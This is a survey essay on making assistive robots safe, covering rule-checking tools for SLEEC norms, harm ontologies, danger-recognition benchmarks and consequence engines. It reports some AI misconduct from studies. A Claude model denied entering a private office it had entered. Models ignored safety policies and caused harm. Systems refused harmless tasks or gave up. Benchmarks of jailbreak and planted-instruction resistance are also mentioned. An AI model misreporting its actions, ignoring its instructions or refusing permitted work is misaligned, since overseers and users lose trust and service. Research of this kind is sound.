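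They define "highly distressed" by combining heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, adjusted for age. For a 40-year-old, they class a heart rate of 90 to 153 beats per minute as medium and only a rate above 180 as high. Those figures match the usual guidance for exercise, which sets a target zone of 50 to 85% of a maximum heart rate of 180. Someone sitting on the bed in tears at 120 beats per minute would therefore register as medium, so the rule could fail because of its thresholds even if it is otherwise sound.

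Assadi and Inverardi also object to the word "unless". In earlier formalisations, it means "or", so "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" becomes "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed", which is still true if the robot opens the curtains while the user is undressed. They prefer a chain of conditions: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user isn't highly distressed, keep them closed; otherwise, open them. The programmer has to rewrite the conditions as well as the keywords, because a chain that began with "if the user asks, open the curtains" would never reach the exceptions.

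### Checking a set of rules

The curtain rule above contains a conflict that is easy to miss. Suppose an undressed user asks for the curtains to be opened and the robot refuses, so the rule bans it from opening them for ten minutes. The refusal greatly distresses the user, who asks again two minutes later. The distress exception, which was meant for exactly this situation, now requires the robot to open the curtains within a minute, but the ban has eight minutes left.

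Software can find such problems. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for five kinds of fault. The last column shows how many faults Feng and colleagues found with an earlier version of the tool.

| Fault | Meaning | Example | Found in 233 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains on request, and another forbids it | 0 |
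| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a violation in some circumstances | The distressed user's second request | 20 |
| Redundancy | Other rules already guarantee the same behaviour | A 30-minute deadline where other rules impose a 20-minute one | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the robot is there to do | The robot can never call help for an unconscious person | 2 |
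| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something unacceptable | A timer opens the curtains on an undressed user who asked for nothing | 38 |

The tool translates the rules into logic and searches for possible histories of events. To test whether a rule is redundant, it looks for a history that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If no such history can exist, the rule is redundant. To test whether the rules are insufficient, someone first describes an unwanted outcome, and the tool looks for a history in which the robot obeys every rule and the outcome still occurs.

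The 233 rules came from nine projects, including care robots, a driver-monitoring system and a drone that looks for tree diseases. The teams included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist. They had already reviewed their rules by hand and agreed on them, which probably explains the absence of vacuous conflicts. The tool took less than a minute per project and found 68 genuine problems, with six false alarms. The paper's abstract gives a total of 62, and Kolyakov and colleagues report 40 for what seem to be the same rules. The dressing robot had the most exceptions, with 39 in 31 rules, but only one conflict and one gap. The people who judged whether each problem was genuine co-authored the study but had no part in developing the tool.

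More than half of the problems were gaps, and the teams most often repaired a fault by adding a rule. But the tool can only find a gap if somebody has described the unwanted outcome. A harm graph has the same limitation, since a link that someone forgot to add looks the same as the absence of harm.

The tool also cannot check whether a consistent set of rules makes sense. Another rule from Townsend and colleagues requires the robot to close the curtains when it dresses someone, unless the room is on the third floor or above. Under both rules, a robot on the fifth floor may leave the curtains open while it undresses the user, but must refuse to open them if they are closed. The tool reports no problem because no history of events violates both rules.

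### A repair that goes wrong

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) follows a set of rules from the first draft to a check of the robot's design. The robot helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user doesn't agree, in which case it must refrain from calling for four minutes. If a smoke alarm goes off, it must call within two minutes.

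The first problem is that rules can conflict. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must call for help by the third minute but may not call before the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues resolve this by shortening the ban to one minute. That makes the rules consistent, but the user's refusal then stops binding the robot after a minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke would have removed the conflict and kept the full ban when there is no smoke.

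The second problem is that the rule is too restrictive. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the robot would never call for help for the person who needs it most. The researchers add a measure, userResponsive, and apply the ban only when the user is responsive and doesn't agree. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers. However, a later passage in the paper says the software enforcing the repaired rule blocks the call unless the user agrees or a fire alarm takes priority. Software built that way would again block calls for an unconscious person when no fire alarm is active.

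After repairing the rules, the researchers check a model of the robot against them. In one candidate design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it dealt with an emergency. The checker found a sequence of events in which five minutes passed between the fall and the call, when the rule allows only four. If the developers cannot make the rules consistent or build a robot that follows them, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project, and they count that cancellation as a success for the process.

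### Drafting and repairing rules by machine

The checkers treat the terms in a rule as symbols without meaning. Suppose one rule requires a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person sees the conflict at once, but the checker misses it because it has no information that muting and warning exclude each other. An ontology could supply that fact, but *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) considers one too laborious and costly to build for every application.

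They asked a language model for the missing relations instead. A program then removed proposals that contradicted one another, leaving 103 relations, such as "these two events can't happen together", for the same nine projects. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist voted on all 103 and accepted 53. With these relations added, the checker found 13 new problems: six vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies. Neither the manual review nor the earlier check had found any of the six conflicts.

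Newer models would probably make fewer bad suggestions than those from 2024, but people would still have to approve them, because a false relation can make rules seem to conflict when they don't, or make a useful rule look redundant.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) also uses a model to suggest repairs. The model explains each conflict in plain English and proposes two ways to fix it. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to correct four planted errors. Each group fixed all four with the model and two without it. Both groups worked with the model first, so practice can't explain the difference. Some of the suggestions contained syntax errors. The study measured errors fixed, time taken and number of attempts, but not whether the repaired rules were good, so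 a repair that cut a user's refusal to one minute would count as a success.

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) use fixed templates to generate SLEEC rules automatically from a diagram of the system's goals. They tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors patients' health. The checker found that when a patient reduces their consent while the system is tracking them outdoors, one rule requires the tracking to stop and another requires it to continue.

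Two requirements engineers and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution, without any patient taking part. The system's engineer explained that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits them, and they dropped the rule that would have stopped the tracking. The new rules are consistent, but the sensors still collect data that the patient had asked not to have collected. The software found the conflict, but the outcome depended on which people took part in resolving it.

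### Defending a finished requirement

A consistent rule still needs a justification that an outsider can examine. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives SLEEC rules a precise logical form and also calls for an ethical review of the whole system.

Porter, Habli and colleagues offer a format for such a review in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). They adapt the assurance case, a structured argument that safety engineers use to show a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British offshore industry adopted safety cases after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

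An assurance case puts the main claim at the top, divides it into smaller claims and supports each of these with evidence. For Porter and colleagues, the main claim is that using the system in a given setting is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably object. Four principles supply the smaller claims, and a fifth, transparency, supports them all. For the dressing robot, the argument might look like this:

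| Principle | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | The robot helps the user live at home | A trial with users and carers |
| Nonmaleficence | It causes no unjustified harm | Error rates for detecting undress and distress, and a record of why distress outweighs privacy |
| Autonomy | It follows instructions unless an agreed exception applies | The checked rules and tests of voice recognition |
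| Justice | No group bears an unfair share of the risk | Tests on people with different bodies and styles of dress |

The evidence column includes facts that the rules omit. If the camera mistakes one undressed user in twenty for a dressed one, the robot will expose that person while following its rule correctly. The argument must also cover everyone affected, including the neighbour across the street, whom the curtain rule leaves out.

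Porter and colleagues illustrate the format with an imaginary robot taxi service, so we don't yet know how well it works on a real product. They intend it to support human judgement, and the rules depend heavily on how people interpret the word "reasonably". For example, a user who would rather be upset than seen naked could reasonably object to the distress exception. The developers would then have to change the rule or let each user choose.

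### Combining rules with an ontology

SLEEC rules and harm ontologies have complementary weaknesses. An ontology can record that a surgeon's incision is a local harm, but it contains no rule permitting the incision. Verbs such as "restrain" pose the same problem, because whether the act is acceptable depends on consent and purpose. Rules supply permissions and priorities, but a checker can't apply them until someone defines their terms. The norms in IEEE 7007 have a similar gap, since they rely on labels such as "unsafe" that someone else must assign.

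An ontology could also reduce the number of rules. The dressing robot has one rule about curtains and another that allows a video call for help only if a distressed user is fully dressed. Both protect an undressed person from being seen. A designer could instead record in the ontology that an undressed person is vulnerable to a loss of privacy and is exposed when someone else can see them. A single rule against exposing an undressed person would then cover curtains, video calls and open doors. It would also remove the oddity on the fifth floor, because the robot would check in both cases whether anyone could see in.

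The ontology can represent the loss of privacy and the distress as two harms to the same person, but it could not supply the distress exception, because the people who write the rules must decide which harm outweighs the other. The combination also leaves some of the work that Feng and colleagues wanted to avoid, since somebody must still define "view" well enough for a robot to recognise a window, a mirror and a camera.

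### When to stop adding exceptions

The dressing robot's designers could keep adding exceptions indefinitely. The user may be undressed behind a screen, or may want the curtains open to signal to a neighbour for help. The philosopher John Horty, whom Townsend and colleagues cite, doubts that anyone can write a rule with every qualification included, let alone learn it or reason with it. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1950 about rules for human conduct. If they are right, every SLEEC rule is incomplete, and the robot will eventually follow one when it shouldn't.

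Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge hold that a moral principle can be complete if it refers to all the relevant exceptions at once. But a robot can't evaluate a condition such as "and no other relevant exception applies", so such a principle would not give an engineer a finished rule.

Townsend and colleagues accept that the list of exceptions can never be complete, but argue that it doesn't have to be. A default with exceptions is a provisional conclusion, which people can withdraw when they learn something new. Rule-writers should stop refining a rule when further work no longer increases their confidence in it, and start again when a new concern appears.

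This is a good account of how people reason, but confidence is a poor signal for when to stop. The teams in the 233-rule study had reviewed and agreed on their rules, yet the checker still found 38 gaps. Calinescu and colleagues list when a rule set is sufficient as an open problem and call for formal stopping criteria. A person can also see that a rule doesn't fit an unforeseen case, whereas a robot will apply the default.

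Designers can reduce the harm from forgotten exceptions by choosing the default carefully. If the robot opens the curtains whenever no exception applies, each forgotten exception may expose someone. If it first asks, "Is it all right if people can see in?", a forgotten exception usually just delays the user by a few seconds. An emergency rule should instead default to calling for help, because someone who has collapsed may be unable to answer a question.

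## How well current robot models recognise danger

A robot can use a harm ontology's entry for scissors only if its software detects the scissors on the table. Likewise, a rule to call for help when someone has collapsed has no effect if the robot mistakes the person for a pile of laundry. For this recognition, many robots now use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text.

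A vision-language model could replace the ontology. It has learned from training data that knives cut and kettles scald, so a developer can show it a scene and ask what might go wrong, without listing hazards in advance. Tests since 2025 suggest that such models recognise danger well in written descriptions and less well in video, and are unreliable when they control a robot themselves.

### Robot constitutions

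In 2009, roboticists gave this reason for not building Asimov's laws into robots: the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind answer in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that language models can now take rules in English directly. Their paper introduces a way to generate such rules and the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests them.

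The benchmark covers "semantic safety", meaning common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves. The researchers couldn't stage real accidents, so they started with ordinary pictures from robots and head-mounted cameras in homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with instructions that were desirable, neutral or undesirable in each. Other parts of the benchmark use only text, including some scenarios based on hospital injury reports. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is to forget the guard.

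The model under test must classify each instruction as undesirable or not, and the right answer often depends on context. Cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw is appropriate for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. A harm graph represents danger as a relation for the same reason.

A constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of a model's prompt. The process that generates an undesirable instruction also generates a rule against it, and the researchers combined these rules into constitutions of very different lengths. Another automatic process amends the rules to make them more nuanced, which raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

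The model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time when it used a generated constitution, which was better than with human-written constitutions or none. This was the highest of many scores on the same benchmark, so it probably slightly overstates how well the method works. People were judging desirability, which includes preferences as well as injuries, so 84.3% is not the share of dangers that the model recognised.

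### How ASIMOV-2.0 tests a model

In September 2025 the laboratory followed up with ASIMOV-2.0, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 2023 injury reports from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects them from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals, and rebalanced the reports across diagnoses. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

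Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each report into a short scenario and added an action a robot might take in response. In the pill case, the robot tells the grandmother what the boy has in his mouth. A second model criticised each draft, and Gemini revised it until the quality was high enough. Five people then answered the safety questions about each scenario, and the researchers discarded scenarios on which the five disagreed too much.

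| Part | Size | Material | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 scenarios | Text | Name the likeliest injury and its severity, then judge how an action would change the risk |
| Video | 287 clips of 5 to 10 seconds, 94 of them with a realistic injury | Generated video | Say whether someone could get hurt and how, and find the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented it |
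| Constraints | 164 images, each with a limit on the robot | Generated images | Point to objects that the robot may handle |

For the constraints, the researchers wrote a taxonomy, inspired by industrial robot standards, that includes limits on payload, grip, reach and temperature. One robot, for example, can lift 10 kg with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and can't lift anything heavier. The model is given a picture and has to point to the items that meet these limits. The answer counts as a violation if it points to any item that doesn't.

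The researchers removed video clips that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics. They kept only clips for which the five people's estimates of the last useful moment had a standard deviation below one second.

### What the 2025 models could do

These are scores for models from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the injury, from text | 92.3% on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
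| Judge whether the injury would be highly severe, from text | 88.7% on average for the same three models |
| Judge an action's effect on the risk, from text | 74% for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% for the top models |
| Recognise the risk in a video | 40% below text for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Find the last moment to intervene | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second in 56% of videos |
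| Obey the limits of the robot's own body | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The score for naming injuries is limited evidence that a robot would recognise danger, because the model chooses from four options, whereas a robot has to identify the danger without a list. The text scenarios also barely test for false alarms, because people judged that only 6 of the 319 carried no risk of injury. The videos test this better, because two-thirds of them show no realistic injury.

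The models were noticeably worse at judging actions than at identifying risks, and judging actions is closer to a robot's real task. A robot that correctly identifies a poisoning risk can still make things worse by trying to pull a pill out of a boy's mouth.

An average timing error of 0.75 seconds is large for a moving robot. A light arm moving at 0.43 m/s, the calculated speed limit for a hand trapped against a worktop, travels 32 cm in that time. The direction of the error also matters, because intervening half a second early may be harmless where intervening half a second late causes an injury. Jindal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to pick earlier moments than GPT-5. However, Google's software generated both the scenarios and the videos, which may have given Gemini an advantage.

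The violation rate measures both safety and whether a model understands the request. In one image, a climbing rope is glowing and smoking from friction, and the robot must not touch anything hot. The model identified the rope as dangerously hot but pointed at it anyway, because it interpreted the request as "find the objects that break the rule". This is still a failure, but more knowledge about heat wouldn't fix it. A model could also avoid all violations by pointing at nothing.

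Jindal and colleagues report the most errors for limits on the robot's gripper, and suggest that the models' training included too little about robot hardware. The evidence for this is thin, because gripper limits also make up 23% of the images, more than any other kind. They account for 26% of Claude Opus 4.1's violations and 20% of GPT-5's, which is about what one would expect if they were no harder than the other kinds.

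Models did better when they could reason at length before answering. Smaller models gained the most, which matters because a robot may need a small, fast model that runs on board. The researchers also trained a robotics model on 200 further images with worked examples that followed an explicit checklist: list every object, mark whether each one satisfies the limit, then point only to those that do. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise violations. The resulting model had the lowest violation rate of all, and its reasoning was half as long.

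### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, is a vision-language model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a second model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains over the previous version, ER 1.6, in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In the reported tests, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

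They also report that the model finds the moment of an event in a video with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error isn't comparable with the 0.75 seconds in ASIMOV-2.0, because their events include moments such as when to stop pouring coffee.

The release came with a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests to use a tool, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These tests are useful because a robot that can't tell whether a box is too heavy should ask before lifting it over someone's foot. Google DeepMind gives the details in a separate technical report, *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Evaluations*. In *ARC*, which proposes a certification scheme for robots, Eide and Holt (2026) object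 that the benchmark tests only the model and so misses sensor errors and imprecise movements.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical use, including in healthcare, transportation and any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, this could rule out using the model in a robot that carries scissors past a toddler. The company's earlier *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* similarly warns that stopping when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

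A newer model followed on 10 November 2026, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. On the same day, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark that tests how well models resist prompts designed to get around a robot's safeguards. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports the company's figure that its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of the time. But most household accidents involve no malicious prompt, so a robot also has to recognise dangers in innocent requests.

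### Models in control of a robot

In late 2026 other researchers let general-purpose models control robot arms directly. Robocurve's RoboHarm benchmark tested three models on five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. A trial without a refusal didn't necessarily end in harm, because the arm could also fumble the task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) summarises a smaller test in which GPT-6 Astra attempted five tasks once each with a real arm and brought about the harmful outcome in all five.

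In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test called RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some requests are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others are harmless but have a dangerous shortcut, such as moving a cup to its coaster when a laptop lies between them. In a third group, a hazard arises midway through the task, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket as the robot lifts a dumbbell towards it. The rest test whether the robot ignores instructions planted in the scene and remembers earlier facts, such as a pan being hot. The harm rate includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

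The researchers ran each model with and without LEASH, a set of safeguards they designed. LEASH gives the model a written safety policy. It also gives the policy to a separate, faster model, which checks the task, each action and certain irreversible steps against the camera images before the robot proceeds.

| Model | Harm in simulation | With LEASH | Harm on the real arm | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
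| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The models did worst on harmless requests that the robot could fulfil by a dangerous shortcut. GPT-6 Astra, for example, delivered a cup of milk to the right basket but carried it over a power strip. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models rarely plan for safety without an explicit policy. This supports writing down harm knowledge, even for models that score well on questions about danger.

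The LEASH results need some caution because no harm in 13 runs is still compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%. The same team wrote the policy and the test, and it didn't run the policy and the checks separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Four models completed 11 of the 13 real tasks safely with LEASH, and the two they all failed were moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a small knife. In those two tasks, the robots mostly avoided harm by not doing the job. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks.

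A low harm rate can also come from excessive caution. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in an adapted version of the test, but it completed only 28.2% of the runs safely. For example, it refused to put down a plate after a user mentioned a peanut allergy.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) compared what five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote and did in six everyday scenarios. Each model first answered written questions and then steered a simulated robot. The written answers were nearly always harmless, but when Claude Haiku 5.5 controlled the robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these are not real-world rates.

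Their explanation is that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. If so, a harm ontology would not have prevented many of these failures. A graph that links toddlers and blades to punctures can't be used to identify the danger if the robot doesn't detect that it is holding a blade. The milk over the power strip looks like a different kind of mistake. The model could plausibly see both objects but didn't account for what a spill would do. An ontology can help with this second kind because it makes the robot check for the hazard even if the model overlooks it.

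### Coverage

Learned recognition covers far more dangers than any existing ontology. Nobody had to tell the models in ASIMOV-2.0 that a child with his grandmother's pill in his mouth might be poisoned, whereas an ontology would need somebody to link pills, mouths and poisoning. But a reviewer can search an ontology for button batteries and find that the entry is missing. The only way to find out what a neural network has learned about button batteries is to test it on examples, and a correct text answer is weak evidence of what the robot will do.

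Requiring explicit facts can also create gaps in a robot's knowledge. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a system in which robots improve their own instructions but may add only facts that a software tool has reported. The tools report the position of the gripper's tip, but the back of one finger sits 12 mm lower. In six of the seven unsafe test episodes, the robot lowered the tip to 12 mm above the table, so the finger was almost touching the table and hit it when the gripper closed. The robot could never learn about the finger because none of its tools reported the finger's position. The rule does keep guessed numbers out of the instructions, and a designer could solve this case by entering the finger's length by hand.

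### Explicit lists inside the benchmarks

Even benchmarks for learned recognition depend on explicit accounts of harm, because someone must decide what counts as danger before a model can be tested. ASIMOV-2.0 uses NEISS diagnostic codes as the correct answers to "what injury is most likely?" and draws the limits on the robot from a taxonomy of constraints. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn images and instructions into movements, has 13 safety categories and 66 base scenarios. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) goes further and generates its hazards from a formal language for describing scenes and constraints.

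A model can therefore get a perfect score and still miss harms that the list leaves out. Emergency departments record burns and fractures, but they don't record an old man's embarrassment when a robot humiliates him in front of his visitors, because he doesn't go to hospital for it. The codes also describe injuries more than their causes. A model that correctly answers "burns" hasn't shown that it can identify which pan to move, which a feature specification would have to include.

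Jindal and colleagues define one set of constraint types, including payload and workspace limits, but count their images under partly different names, such as "commonsense physicality". Researchers who wanted to add images to their benchmark would have to guess how the two sets correspond. An ontology with shared definitions would prevent this confusion.

### Explaining and changing a judgement

A learned model with a constitution can explain its decisions quite well. Sermanet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a picture of a kitchen and an instruction to leave it unattended with the stove on. The model rejected the instruction, cited the rule about potential hazards and suggested turning off the stove first, an answer that a carer or technician could use.

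But nothing ensures that a model's explanation matches what it did. When the specially trained model in ASIMOV-2.0 reasons about the hot rope, it seems to list the same coil of rope on the ground as both forbidden and allowed, and then points to it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a more serious mismatch in 62 of 100 simulations, where Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. By contrast, when a reasoner concludes that scissors endanger Leo, the facts and rules that explain the conclusion are also the ones used to calculate it, so an investigator can check each step.

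Rules in plain language are easy to change. Sermanet and colleagues see it as an advantage that people can read and edit them, and don't recommend any one constitution because laws and customs differ. A family could add "never hand Leo anything from the sewing box" without knowing formal logic. Editing an ontology takes more expertise, and changing what a network has learned takes new training, though 200 examples were enough to reduce violations in ASIMOV-2.0.

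Getting the model to follow the new rule is the harder part. In some simulated runs of RoboRisk, Gemini 4 Argon appeared not to follow the safety policy. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes another study in which robot agents told to avoid obstacles still knocked them aside in most episodes. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, prescriptive constitutions held up better when the underlying model was compromised, while very short ones depended more on the model being well-intentioned.

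### Guarantees

A reasoner guarantees that its conclusions follow from its facts and axioms. But the facts come from the same kind of vision software that the learned approach uses, so the reasoner can't guarantee that they describe the kitchen correctly. A vision-language model offers no such guarantee at any stage, and its developers' restrictions on use reflect this.

Developers can get firmer assurances by checking the robot's behaviour against precise conditions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a method called SAFE-SMART, which translates safety requirements from ordinary language into temporal logic, a notation for specifying what must happen and when. A program can then check a recorded movement against the requirement. The check is exact, but somebody has to confirm that the translation preserves the original meaning, as with any formal requirement.

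Even if a robot recognises danger perfectly, its response may be unsafe. Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid when someone comes near. Stopping is safe for most machines, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing after it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that the robot could fall on the person if its control software fails at that moment, and that the time it needs to stop depends on where it is in its stride. A harm ontology for such a robot would need an entry for its falling.

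### Combining the two

Several recent systems use a learned model to interpret the scene and plan, and explicit rules to limit what the robot may do. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), the planning model reads its skills, locations and conditions from the same specifications that a separate program enforces, so any change a designer makes to a condition applies to both planning and enforcement. LEASH is similar, but its policy is a prompt, and a second learned model decides whether an action complies.

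*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) uses numerical rules based on the ISO standard for industrial robots. One limits the robot to 30% of its maximum speed when a person is less than a metre away. A monitor checks compliance, and the robot must stop if its camera disconnects. The paper says that no safety rule depends on the camera's accuracy, because the camera has no safety rating. This is hard to accept, since the distance rules use the camera's measurements. If the camera reads 1.2 metres when the person is 0.8 metres away, the one-metre rule won't slow the robot down.

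A harm graph could extend these systems by supplying the conditions to check. The graph would record that pointed objects endanger toddlers within reach, the vision-language model would check only whether Leo can reach the scissors, and ordinary code would act on the result. The model would no longer have to identify the danger unprompted, which RoboRisk suggests is a weak point.

*Tripwire* (2026) tested something close to the last two steps. In its system, an agent writes small monitoring programs for a robot arm. One program uses a vision model to check repeatedly whether a person's hand or arm is close to the robot. Over 168 simulated scenes, the robot touched the person in 86 with its original control model, 66 with an agent that had no monitors, and 32 with an agent that had them. But in 71 of the episodes with monitors, the robot neither touched the person nor finished the task, and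 in 64 of those the agent had given up.

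## Choosing actions while the robot is running

A robot that recognises a danger must still choose what to do about it. Suppose Leo is running towards an open cellar hatch. A household robot could block his path and knock him over, shout for Anna, or stay where it is. A harm graph can record that the hatch endangers Leo. To choose an action, the robot must also predict how each one would affect him, compare the results and determine whether it is responsible for protecting him.

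### The consequence engine

A consequence engine is a program that simulates each action open to the robot before the robot takes one. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a design that works as follows:

1. A tracking system reports where the robot, the people and the hazards are.
2. For each available action, the engine simulates the next few seconds, including what the people will do.
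3. It scores the predicted danger to the robot and to each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. A rule compares the scores. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule passes on the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it passes on only those that are least dangerous to the person.
5. The robot's ordinary controller picks from the actions that remain, and the process starts again.

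In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before they reach the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

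The person's scores differ, so the rule permits only "ahead right", although two other actions are safer for the robot. A fall scores 10 whether the robot pushes the person in or stands by. This scoring fits Asimov's full First Law, which also forbids allowing harm through inaction, but not the principle of nonmaleficence, which gives more weight to causing harm than to allowing it.

Someone has to define what counts as a bad outcome for the engine. According to an article on Robohub, "bad" could mean unsafe, unethical or forbidden by a standard such as ISO 13482. A harm ontology could supply the definition by listing which predicted outcomes count as harms.

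Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One carried the engine, and others stood in for humans who couldn't detect a virtual hole 60 cm square. For these tests, the researchers replaced the if-then rule with a formula that added scores for danger and for progress towards the robot's goal. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half-second it could simulate the next ten seconds for about 30 possible actions.

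The robot always intercepted a single human heading for the hole. When two humans headed for the hole at once, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. Winfield (2014) describes on his blog one of the failures, in which the robot wavered between them and saved neither. The successes came from chance differences in timing, which let the engine detect one human's danger before the other's.

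The researchers deliberately added no rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethics, rather than engineering, should determine it. That is a fair point about whom to save, but the robot would probably have saved more of them by committing to either one, even at random, than by wavering.

The robot also relied on an external camera system to track everything, a laptop to run the simulations, and an arena layout that the programmers had entered in advance. The engine assumed that the humans would keep moving in a straight line, which is a poor assumption for toddlers because they often change direction.

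### What model checking established

Experiments cover only the situations that researchers stage. In model checking, a program explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to a new version of the engine, which was closer to the if-then rule than to the formula in the e-pucks. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid, with a hole in the centre and two humans who might step towards the hole at each turn.

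They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove the narrower property that a person doesn't fall in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

A robot can satisfy this property and still do badly, because the property doesn't require it to stay where it can help. The first human never fell, but the second fell 71.9% of the time because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, with the hole in the way.

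Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine separately from the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human or the robot falls into the hole, or either has a collision. In all 65,536 cases, the engine avoided actions that it predicted would put the human in the hole, unless every action would. This is a strong result about how the engine chooses, but the human's safety still depends on the predictions being right.

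They list several limitations. Their engine rates an outcome as equally bad in every context, and it looks only one action ahead, so it may lead the robot into a position where every later option is bad. Its priorities also come from outside the engine. When several people are at risk, it adds up their scores to minimise the number harmed, but nonmaleficence rules out this trade-off when it means harming one person to save others.

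### Later engines

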